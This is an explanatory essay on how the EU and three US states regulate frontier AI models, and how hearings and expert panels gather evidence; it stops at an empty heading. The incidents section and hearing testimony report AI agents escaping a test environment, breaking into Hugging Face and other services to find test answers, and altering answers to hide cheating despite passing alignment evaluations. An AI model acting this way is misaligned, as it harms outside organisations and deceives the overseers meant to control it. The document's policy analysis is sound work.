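# How technical auditors and legislators discuss and regulate advanced AI and general-purpose models

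## The laws, the bodies and the terms

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Since 2024 the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws against the gravest harms that the most capable of these models could cause, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human supervises.

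Few of the people who write and apply these laws could test a model themselves. They question researchers and company executives, appoint expert panels, borrow technical standards, and rely on laboratories and auditors to check the claims of developers, the companies that train the models.

### Why legislators need outsiders

The company that trains a model holds most of the evidence about it. The company picks the training data, runs the early tests, sees the failures, and can use the model internally before anyone else has access. California's legislators described this problem in the findings that open their 2025 statute, SB 53. They wrote that the major developers already publish safety frameworks (documents that set out how a developer measures and limits severe risks), but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted from the copy in AGORA's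 online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains nearly the same sentence.

Legislation also takes a long time. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The group published its final report in June 2025, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and that September Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower bill on the same subject. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the act, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, more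 than a year after Hochul signed the original and long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

Legislators in all four places dealt with this by writing duties that refer to standards, practices and tools outside the statute. The state laws require large developers to explain how they build "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The EU requires tests that use standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. Such phrases can stay in force for years without amendment, but they mean little until somebody writes the standards and builds the tools. Unelected people therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice, which is a reason to care how governments pick them and who checks their work.

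### What the terms mean

EU law and US state law divide the subject differently, so a witness who uses the terms of one can easily mislead a legislator who is thinking in those of the other.

The EU's basic category is the general-purpose AI model. Under the definition that accompanies the EU's *Annex XIII*, such a model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission added a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions,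 and the guidelines behind it do not bind the courts.

The states define a frontier model as a "foundation model", which has broad training data, general output and many possible uses, that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold changes only when the legislature amends it, whereas the frontier in ordinary speech moves whenever somebody releases a better model. A model that meets the statutory definition therefore remains a frontier model long after its rivals have overtaken it.

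In the European Union's *Article 51*, systemic risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It has a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of victims.

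Catastrophic risk, the states' term, has one. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
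- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that the public could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

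If a widely used model biased loan decisions against one ethnic group across Europe, that could be a systemic risk because it would affect fundamental rights at scale, but it could not be a catastrophic risk. If criminals let a model run 2,000 separate frauds of $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but on a plain reading no single incident would come near the states' threshold.

### A test, a standard, an audit and a law

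People also confuse these four terms, which matters more because each refers to a different kind of assurance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses all four. For example, a developer might fear that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

A test, or evaluation, measures how a model performs under particular conditions. Specialists might give the model 50 problems from the relevant laboratory work and find that it solves 40. This result doesn't establish whether 40 is too many.

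A standard is a document, agreed through a recognised procedure, that sets out how to do or measure something. A standard for testing AI models might specify the number of attempts per problem, the tools the model may use and the human experts to compare it with, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. The Illinois act requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates existing standards, but the act itself contains none.

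An audit is an outsider's check of the developer's practices and claims against stated criteria. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the test it promised in its framework, whether it did so before release, and whether the published summary is accurate. The auditor can do this without querying the model.

The Illinois act makes the framework compulsory, requires a yearly audit, and lets the state's Attorney General sue for a penalty. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, so if its framework sets one at 45 problems solved out of 50, a model that solves 40 does not trigger it, and the auditor can truthfully report full compliance. Neither this act nor its counterparts in California and New York forbid releasing a model above a fixed level of danger, but they can punish a developer that breaks its own published rules, misleads the public about the risk, or hides an incident.

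### The four laws and the bodies that apply them

| Law | Who is covered | Dates | Deadline for reporting an incident | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk | Fines by the Commission | European Commission |
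| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; most duties only for large ones | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Illinois General Assembly |

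All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Law firms' summaries disagree about when some of the Illinois requirements begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the framework, the transparency reports on new models and the incident reports together after the words "beginning January 1, 2028". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) applies that date only to the framework and the audit. The statute supports this reading because it sets no later date for transparency and incident reports, so they fall due when the act takes effect in 2027. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should make little practical difference, since California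 uses the same thresholds and already requires a framework.

In the EU, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. For the first year, the Commission offered to cooperate with developers. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that this period ended on 2 August 2026.

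Only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces this chapter. Several bodies advise it. The European AI Board has one representative from each member state, and an advisory forum includes members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The EU scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

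None of the states built an agency of comparable size for the purpose. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in Illinois they go to the Emergency Management Agency. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services. Each state's Attorney General brings the court cases. At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Under all three state statutes, a developer may meet the incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that the state has accepted as equivalent. Illinois will accept only federal rules that also require independent audits.

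### Working out who is covered

Whether a law applies depends first on the number of operations that went into training. A good approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

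Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it uses more than 10²⁵ training operations. This model uses about six times that many and passes the threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens, a sixth of the way through training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of knowing that it will, and a developer planning a run of this size knows early. In the same notification, it may argue that the model is less capable than the Act presumes. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

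The same model is not a frontier model under the US state laws, because its training used only 60% of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. The states add the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications to that of the original run, so slightly more than 4 × 10²⁵ further operations would make it a frontier model, even if it gained no parameters. Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model counts as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, here 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

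A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but had only $100 million in revenue that year must still publish a short transparency report, with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework, a summary of its risk assessments or, in Illinois, an audit. The general penalty clauses in all three states cover only large developers, so they set no fine for a start-up that breaches its duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company does not come under the full rules until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

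Legislators use computation mostly because a developer can work it out before training begins, even though it is a poor direct measure of danger. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because the full figure is in the developer's own records.

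Training computation is also an incomplete measure of risk. If better methods let a developer match the model above with a tenth of the operations, the new model would need 6 × 10²⁴, below even the EU threshold, and would be no less dangerous. The measure also leaves out the computation a model uses while it works and the tools its users connect to it. California's legislators conceded part of this in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

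The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set. The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy. A developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. Under the European Union's *Article 51* (2024), the Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

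No state agency can bring an individual model under its law the way the EU can. California's department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The EU's approach gives developers less certainty, and it works only if somebody notices the model, which is a large part of the scientific panel's job.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The risk of a model evading its developer's control was hypothetical until July 2026. That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face, in reconstructing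 the break-in, counted about 17,600 actions over five days.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had entered its production infrastructure, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July that the activity was probably its own, informed Hugging Face, and made the matter public the next day. A week later, Modal Labs, another technology company, said that the agents had accessed its systems too, and OpenAI said in an update that the total was four accounts on four services, which it did not name, as Fortune (2026) reported.

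OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in a related incident in May at RubyGems, a site that distributes code for the programming language Ruby. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real systems of other organisations during similar tests. Bengio described the summer's events to the UN Security Council on 23 September and said that independent experts had validated the evidence.

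Of the three states' incident rules, only California's were in force, and it is unclear whether they required anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in. A "critical safety incident" in California generally involves death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in at a few technology companies does not obviously reach that level. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Bengio told the Council that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating, which suggests a duty to report. OpenAI could reply that the agents were in a test of hacking without the usual safeguards, though such a test is not designed to bring out deception.

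In the EU, the difficulty is that the AI Act's definition excludes prototypes not yet on the market, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype. However, DW reported that a recently launched model was also involved. The state laws do cover internal use, and require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk it creates. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. From January 2027, a developer in OpenAI's position will therefore face the same doubt about the definition in three states, and will have 72 hours to resolve it in two of them.

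## Questioning companies and experts in a hearing

A hearing is a session, usually public, in which legislators question witnesses and keep a record of the answers. Most legislatures have the power to hold one, and a committee can arrange it in weeks, so holding one is often their first response when a technical subject becomes urgent. On 10 August 2026, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to ask for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. The New York City Council held a hearing eight weeks later, but without the chief executives.

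### The procedure

The organisers first decide what they want to find out. In the notice for a hearing in January 2026, the New York State Senate listed topics such as which uses of AI count as high-risk, how companies manage risk today and how to audit AI tools for bias. The list is long for a one-day hearing, but each item corresponds to something a bill could contain. The City Council was less specific in its letter to SpaceX. It wrote of assessing whether risks to public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers and businesses called for immediate legislation. A witness could discuss any of these at length without helping anyone draft a clause. A good test of a question is whether the organisers can name the clause its answer would change. If a bill requires an outside review before release, for example, its drafters need to know how long such reviews take and how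 many organisations can do them.

Legislators then choose witnesses. Companies tend to offer policy staff, who can state the company's position but may not know how a particular test went. Former employees can describe what happened inside the company, but only up to the day they left, and some left after a quarrel. Academics and advocates have no product to defend but see less of the evidence. For the January hearing in Albany, Gonzalez (2026), in *Hearing Report*, sorted the witnesses into six panels: labour, industry, organisations that use AI, academics and service providers, advocates, and community representatives. This gives every group a turn, but the people best placed to contradict a company are not on the panel when it testifies.

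The organisers can invite a witness or issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. An invitation is quick and keeps relations friendly, but the company decides whom to send. A subpoena can name a person. It can also help a willing witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because that person is in a stronger position if the law required the testimony. But a company may ignore a subpoena, and the legislature must then go to court or look weak. Often the threat of a subpoena is enough. Menin, the Speaker of the City Council, said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to come only after letters that threatened subpoenas, according to 高 in *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a report on a Chinese financial news site.

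An oath makes lying a crime and makes witnesses careful, so they answer many precise questions with "I'd have to check". Committees therefore need to follow up in writing. Committees of the US Congress call these follow-ups "questions for the record" and often print the answers with the transcript. They work best if the committee sends them within days, sets a deadline and asks who supplied each figure.

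The last step is a report that states which claims the committee accepts. Gonzalez released hers on 13 May, four months after the hearing. Without a report, whoever drafts the bill has to search the transcript. The transcript of the City Council's hearing has 830 turns of speech, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a free archive run by the civic technology group BetaNYC.

### The New York City Council, October 2026

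On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the City Council sat as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022 (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Speaker Julie Menin chaired the session with Carmen De La Rosa, who heads the technology committee. The session lasted just over ten hours, and 106 people spoke, for an average of less than six minutes each.

The Council was considering ten bills. One proposal would forbid anyone to market, sell or deploy an AI system in the city until outside experts had reviewed it. Another would require that a human be able to shut the system down. The fine for breaking either rule would be $25,000. A third proposal would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city collects from AI companies.

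Three former researchers at leading AI companies testified. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, came voluntarily. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

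Kokotajlo's evidence was the most useful for drafting rules about tests. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quotes his account that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", the tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and that OpenAI still took days to discover what they had done. If his account is right, a law that only requires developers to run such tests would not have caught the problem. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He also said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed the deal while two senior policy executives were still reviewing his proposals.

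Coxon and Turner were describing different events (losing control and a takeover), so their figures don't show that expert opinion lies between a third and somewhat over a half. Coxon also made his estimate conditional on the current path, and neither quoted figure comes with a date. Both are sincere judgements by people who know the work, but nobody has a method for measuring what they are estimating.

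Before the hearing, Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that the Council had called Sam Altman of OpenAI and other heads of AI companies. None of them came. According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who leads the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff. Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", and none gave a figure. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best", according to Izaguirre (2026) in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*.

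Dwyer's answer deserves more credit than it got. If the risk is far too high at every number suggested, the company should do the same thing whichever number is right. But the difference matters to a legislator deciding how much of a burden to impose on everyone else, and the answer leaves open what level of risk OpenAI would accept. Menin's question was easy to evade because "quantify the risk in the worst case" could mean the probability of the worst case or the number of people it would kill.

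SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was absent. The Council had subpoenaed Musk and the company on 28 September. *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reports that this was Menin's first use of the subpoena power. The order allowed Musk to send a representative, but nobody appeared. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting, says that the company agreed to testify after the Council announced that it would ask a judge to enforce the order. SpaceXAI testified to the technology committee on 16 October, so no court tested how far the Council's subpoena power reaches.

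SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs. Devin Kim, a former employee, alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot Grok. He told the committee that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal and allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. De La Rosa said the company could not answer basic questions, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

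The bills were still pending in late October, and the technology committee planned more correspondence and legislative proposals. On 26 October the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published written testimony against much of the package. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected that definitions of terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" could cover routine business software, and that several bills would enforce standards nobody had yet written. The Chamber also questioned whether the city needed the bills now that the state had the RAISE Act. The Chamber has an obvious interest in making these objections, but its point about unwritten standards is fair.

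### What a hearing can obtain

Dwyer also told the Council that developers should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep the models under human control. This statement got less attention than her refusal to give a number, but it is more useful, because a legislator can now ask OpenAI for the written case for its next model and for the name of the person who judges whether that case is strong enough. Hearings mainly produce commitments on the record, which are useful only if somebody follows up on them.

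Documents are the next most valuable. Based on Turner's account, a committee could request the 25 pages, the dates each reviewer received them, and the date of the signature. Google could dispute his version, but it would need records to do so.

Admissions matter too, including admissions of ignorance. Castillo Madrid's answer showed that SpaceXAI had sent a witness to a safety hearing who did not know about a former employee's safety complaint. It did not show that Kim was right, but the committee can ask who at the company did know about the complaint.

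A hearing cannot measure a model. Menin came closest on 16 October, when she showed that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. This proved that the safeguard could fail, but a single success gives almost no information about how often it fails, and a clean demonstration would have proved even less. Suppose that a safeguard lets through one forbidden request in 20. The chance that ten attempts in a row all meet a refusal is

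0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so a committee that tried ten times would more often than not see a perfect record. Ten refusals in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. Getting a usable figure takes hundreds of attempts, with requests that the company did not choose, and that is work for a laboratory. The committee's job is to find out whether anyone has done it and to get the result.

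### Turning a vague question into one with a checkable answer

If a legislator asks "Is it safe?", a company can answer "Safety is our highest priority", which nobody can prove false. The legislator can ask a better question by first naming the model and its version, because the company could otherwise answer about whichever one did best. The question should also name the harm, since a model may refuse to help with a weapon and still break into computers. The legislator can then ask for something written down, such as a score, a count or a date, and ask who outside the company has seen the record.

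A legislator might ask, "Before you released this version, did it reach any of the danger thresholds for biological weapons in your safety framework? Please give the date of the test, the score, the threshold, and the name of any outside organisation that saw the results." The question is long and dull to read aloud, and a witness may need a week to answer it. But the answer will be either true or false, and a false one might also breach state laws against misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

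| Vague question | Question with a checkable answer | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Do you take safety seriously? | On 1 October, how many technical employees spent most of their time on safety, out of how many in total? | Staff records; former employees |
| Can you control your agents? | When did the first agent leave the test environment in July, and when did the first employee find out? | System logs; the records of the company that the agents attacked |
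| Do your safeguards work? | In how many of your last 1,000 test requests for a sexualised image of a real person did the released version comply, and who wrote the requests? | Test records; a repeat by an outside laboratory |
| How big is the risk in the worst case? | Has your company estimated the probability that one of its models escapes its control and kills more than 50 people before 2030? What was the estimate, and at what figure would you stop training? | Internal documents; the same question put to other developers |

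The question about the worst case is the weakest of these, because no record can show that an estimate of 5% was correct. Asking it can still establish whether the company made an estimate. Specifying the event and the date lets a committee compare witnesses' answers and prevents a witness from giving Dwyer's reply. A witness makes a significant admission by saying that no such estimate exists or by declining to name a stopping point.

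Some witnesses will avoid even a precise question. When senators asked Altman about his worst fear at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, he talked about jobs. Raw Story's *OpenAI CEO reveals his biggest fear to Senate panel* recounts that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist on the same panel, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that AI could do significant harm to the world. Marcus also suggested at the hearing that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, which now seems less likely. Independent experts can notice when a witness avoids a question even if they are wrong about the technology, which is a good reason to seat them beside the companies.

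### Three other ways to ask

The UN Security Council briefing of 23 September 2026 had more senior witnesses than New York's hearing but weaker powers. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened it during the General Assembly. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio briefed the ambassadors. Stanciuc reports that it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In a briefing, invited speakers make statements and members respond with their governments' positions. There is no oath and little cross-examination, which may be why Altman took part himself but sent a policy official to City Hall twelve days later.

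A briefing suits an argument about what governments should negotiate. Bengio called for licences for frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The governments that would have to agree on any international rule heard both the companies' position and his rebuttal. But a briefing is a poor way to establish a disputed fact, because no one can insist on an answer.

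In the autumn of 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, where senators met with executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg were among those at the first. The argument for privacy was that people would speak more frankly and senators could learn without performing for cameras. But senators in the audience at the first forum could only submit written questions, and its best-known result was that everyone raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. That question was as vague as "is it safe?", so people who wanted opposite laws could all agree to it.

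The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. It proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, and left most questions about regulation to the ordinary committees. Critics, including some who had attended the forums, complained that it was far more specific about money than about rules. More than two years later, Izaguirre described Congress as still inactive on AI. The forums may well have educated the senators, but because they were closed, outsiders cannot trace any sentence of the roadmap to what a witness said there.

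A British select committee works more slowly, and its inquiry ends with a written reply from the government, which neither the City Council nor the Senate forums produced. The committee publishes a call for evidence, prints the submissions, questions witnesses in public and makes numbered recommendations. By convention, the government replies within about two months. In October 2022, the House of Commons committee that covers science and technology opened an inquiry into AI governance. In its interim report of August 2023, the committee listed twelve challenges and urged the government to include an AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans for the coming session. The speech contained no such bill, and in its written reply the government defended its plan to rely on existing regulators.

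The committee did not get its way, at least on the bill, but it received written reasons that it could test in its final report in May 2024. An American committee could do much of this without new powers by numbering its recommendations and asking the responsible agency to answer each one by a fixed date.

### Theatre, and who frames the problem

Critics often dismiss hearings as theatre, and parts of the New York hearing fit that description. The most quoted exchange was a bad question followed by an insult. Much of what the former researchers said was already public. Coxon had given his warning when he resigned in September, Turner had described the Pentagon affair in an essay in July, and Kokotajlo's main example came from OpenAI's own disclosure. Three weeks later, none of the ten bills had become law.

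Defenders of hearings usually reply that publicity is a kind of power, and they are partly right. Four companies testified under oath, which the New York City Council advertised as the first such public testimony since the summer's incidents. A fifth came because its absence had become embarrassing and a court case was likely. Menin also used the hearing to invite current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially. That appeal may or may not have brought Kim to the committee, but the committee can check his figure of three in 200 with a letter and a staff list. The criticism that hearings are for show is right about the parts that reach the news. It is also right about the rest unless the committee sends the letter and can list, two months later, the new facts and documents it has obtained.

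The other common complaint is that companies frame the problem. They know the most, speak with confidence, and can present a choice as a necessity. Bengio accused them of doing this with the race between them. Private meetings make this worse because promises made there leave nothing for anyone to check. At a later Senate hearing, whose transcript Tech Policy Press published, a senator recalled Altman sitting in his office and promising safeguards and "red teams", people who attack a system to find its flaws. The subcommittee had to call former employees of Meta, Google and OpenAI to learn whether such promises had been kept.

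Former employees correct the companies' facts but do not always raise different issues. In New York, Coxon and Dwyer disagreed about nearly everything, but both focused on catastrophe. At the same hearing, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, urged the Council to address the harms AI is already causing New Yorkers. A city council has a stronger case for acting on those harms than on human extinction, and several of the Council's bills address them. A legislature that wants witnesses like Tobin-Miyaji to affect the agenda has to hear them before it settles its questions, because by the ninth hour of a ten-hour hearing the companies and their former staff have already set its focus.

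## Appointing an expert panel to establish the facts

When witnesses at a hearing contradict each other, legislators who haven't read the research can't easily tell who is right. A panel of experts can read the research for them and report what it supports. Three such panels have reported on frontier models since the start of 2025. These panels only advise, unlike the EU scientific panel, which can also issue qualified alerts.

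World leaders commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 to provide evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). In California, Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after vetoing SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's conclusions.

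| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts | The chair leads the writers; over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommended members and the General Assembly appointed them | The governor chose three co-leads, who brought in other scholars |
| Size | Over 30 writers; over 100 experts in all | 40 members | 3 co-leads and 20 advisers and writers |
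| Disagreement | The writers describe it in the text | Members affirm a broad consensus | No recorded dissents; a chapter on outside criticism |
| Policy advice | None | Relevant to policy but not prescriptive | Principles, but no view on any bill |
| Frequency | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs as needed | Once, after a public draft |

### Choosing the members

A single official can appoint a panel quickly. Newsom named the co-leads in his request, and they published a draft within six months. The UN took about as long just to convene its panel. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025, and the panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In between, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported.

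The longer procedure gives every region some members, which matters if governments everywhere are to trust the result. Still, the United States complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the panel, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A national or state legislature doesn't need such an elaborate procedure. It could have the leaders of both parties agree on the names, or ask an academy of sciences to choose. Either method would make the panel harder to dismiss as one politician's picks.

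The right size for a panel depends on how broad its question is. The UN panel has 40 members, and its preliminary report covers seven domains, from agriculture and child safety to security, which averages fewer than six members per domain. A panel advising on one bill can manage with three to five leads if it hires writers and sends drafts to specialists. A group that small can argue about every important sentence, which isn't possible for 40 people who meet mostly online.

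Conflicts of interest are harder to settle, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for a developer, own shares in one or take its research money. Oweke counts four of the UN panel's 40 members whose main job is at a large US technology company. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so after their appointment. It bars UN employees and allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation. But it doesn't specify which interests should disqualify someone, or require anyone to publish the disclosures.

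In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations by individual members. They said this was not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

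Other scientific bodies have dealt with the problem in different ways. Tucker and colleagues cite the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where a standing committee reviews declarations in confidence. Confidentiality probably makes experts easier to recruit, but outsiders then have to trust the committee.

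A sensible rule would distinguish between kinds of interest. Someone who works for a developer or owns shares in one should not write findings about its models, but can still give evidence and comment on drafts. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the 2026 edition, but the independent writers decided what to change. Someone with a research grant from a developer could stay on the panel but not work on passages about that developer. Panel members should also declare interests unrelated to profit. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI, and readers may want to know this when a panel he co-chairs criticises how companies train their models.

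### Deciding what the panel may say

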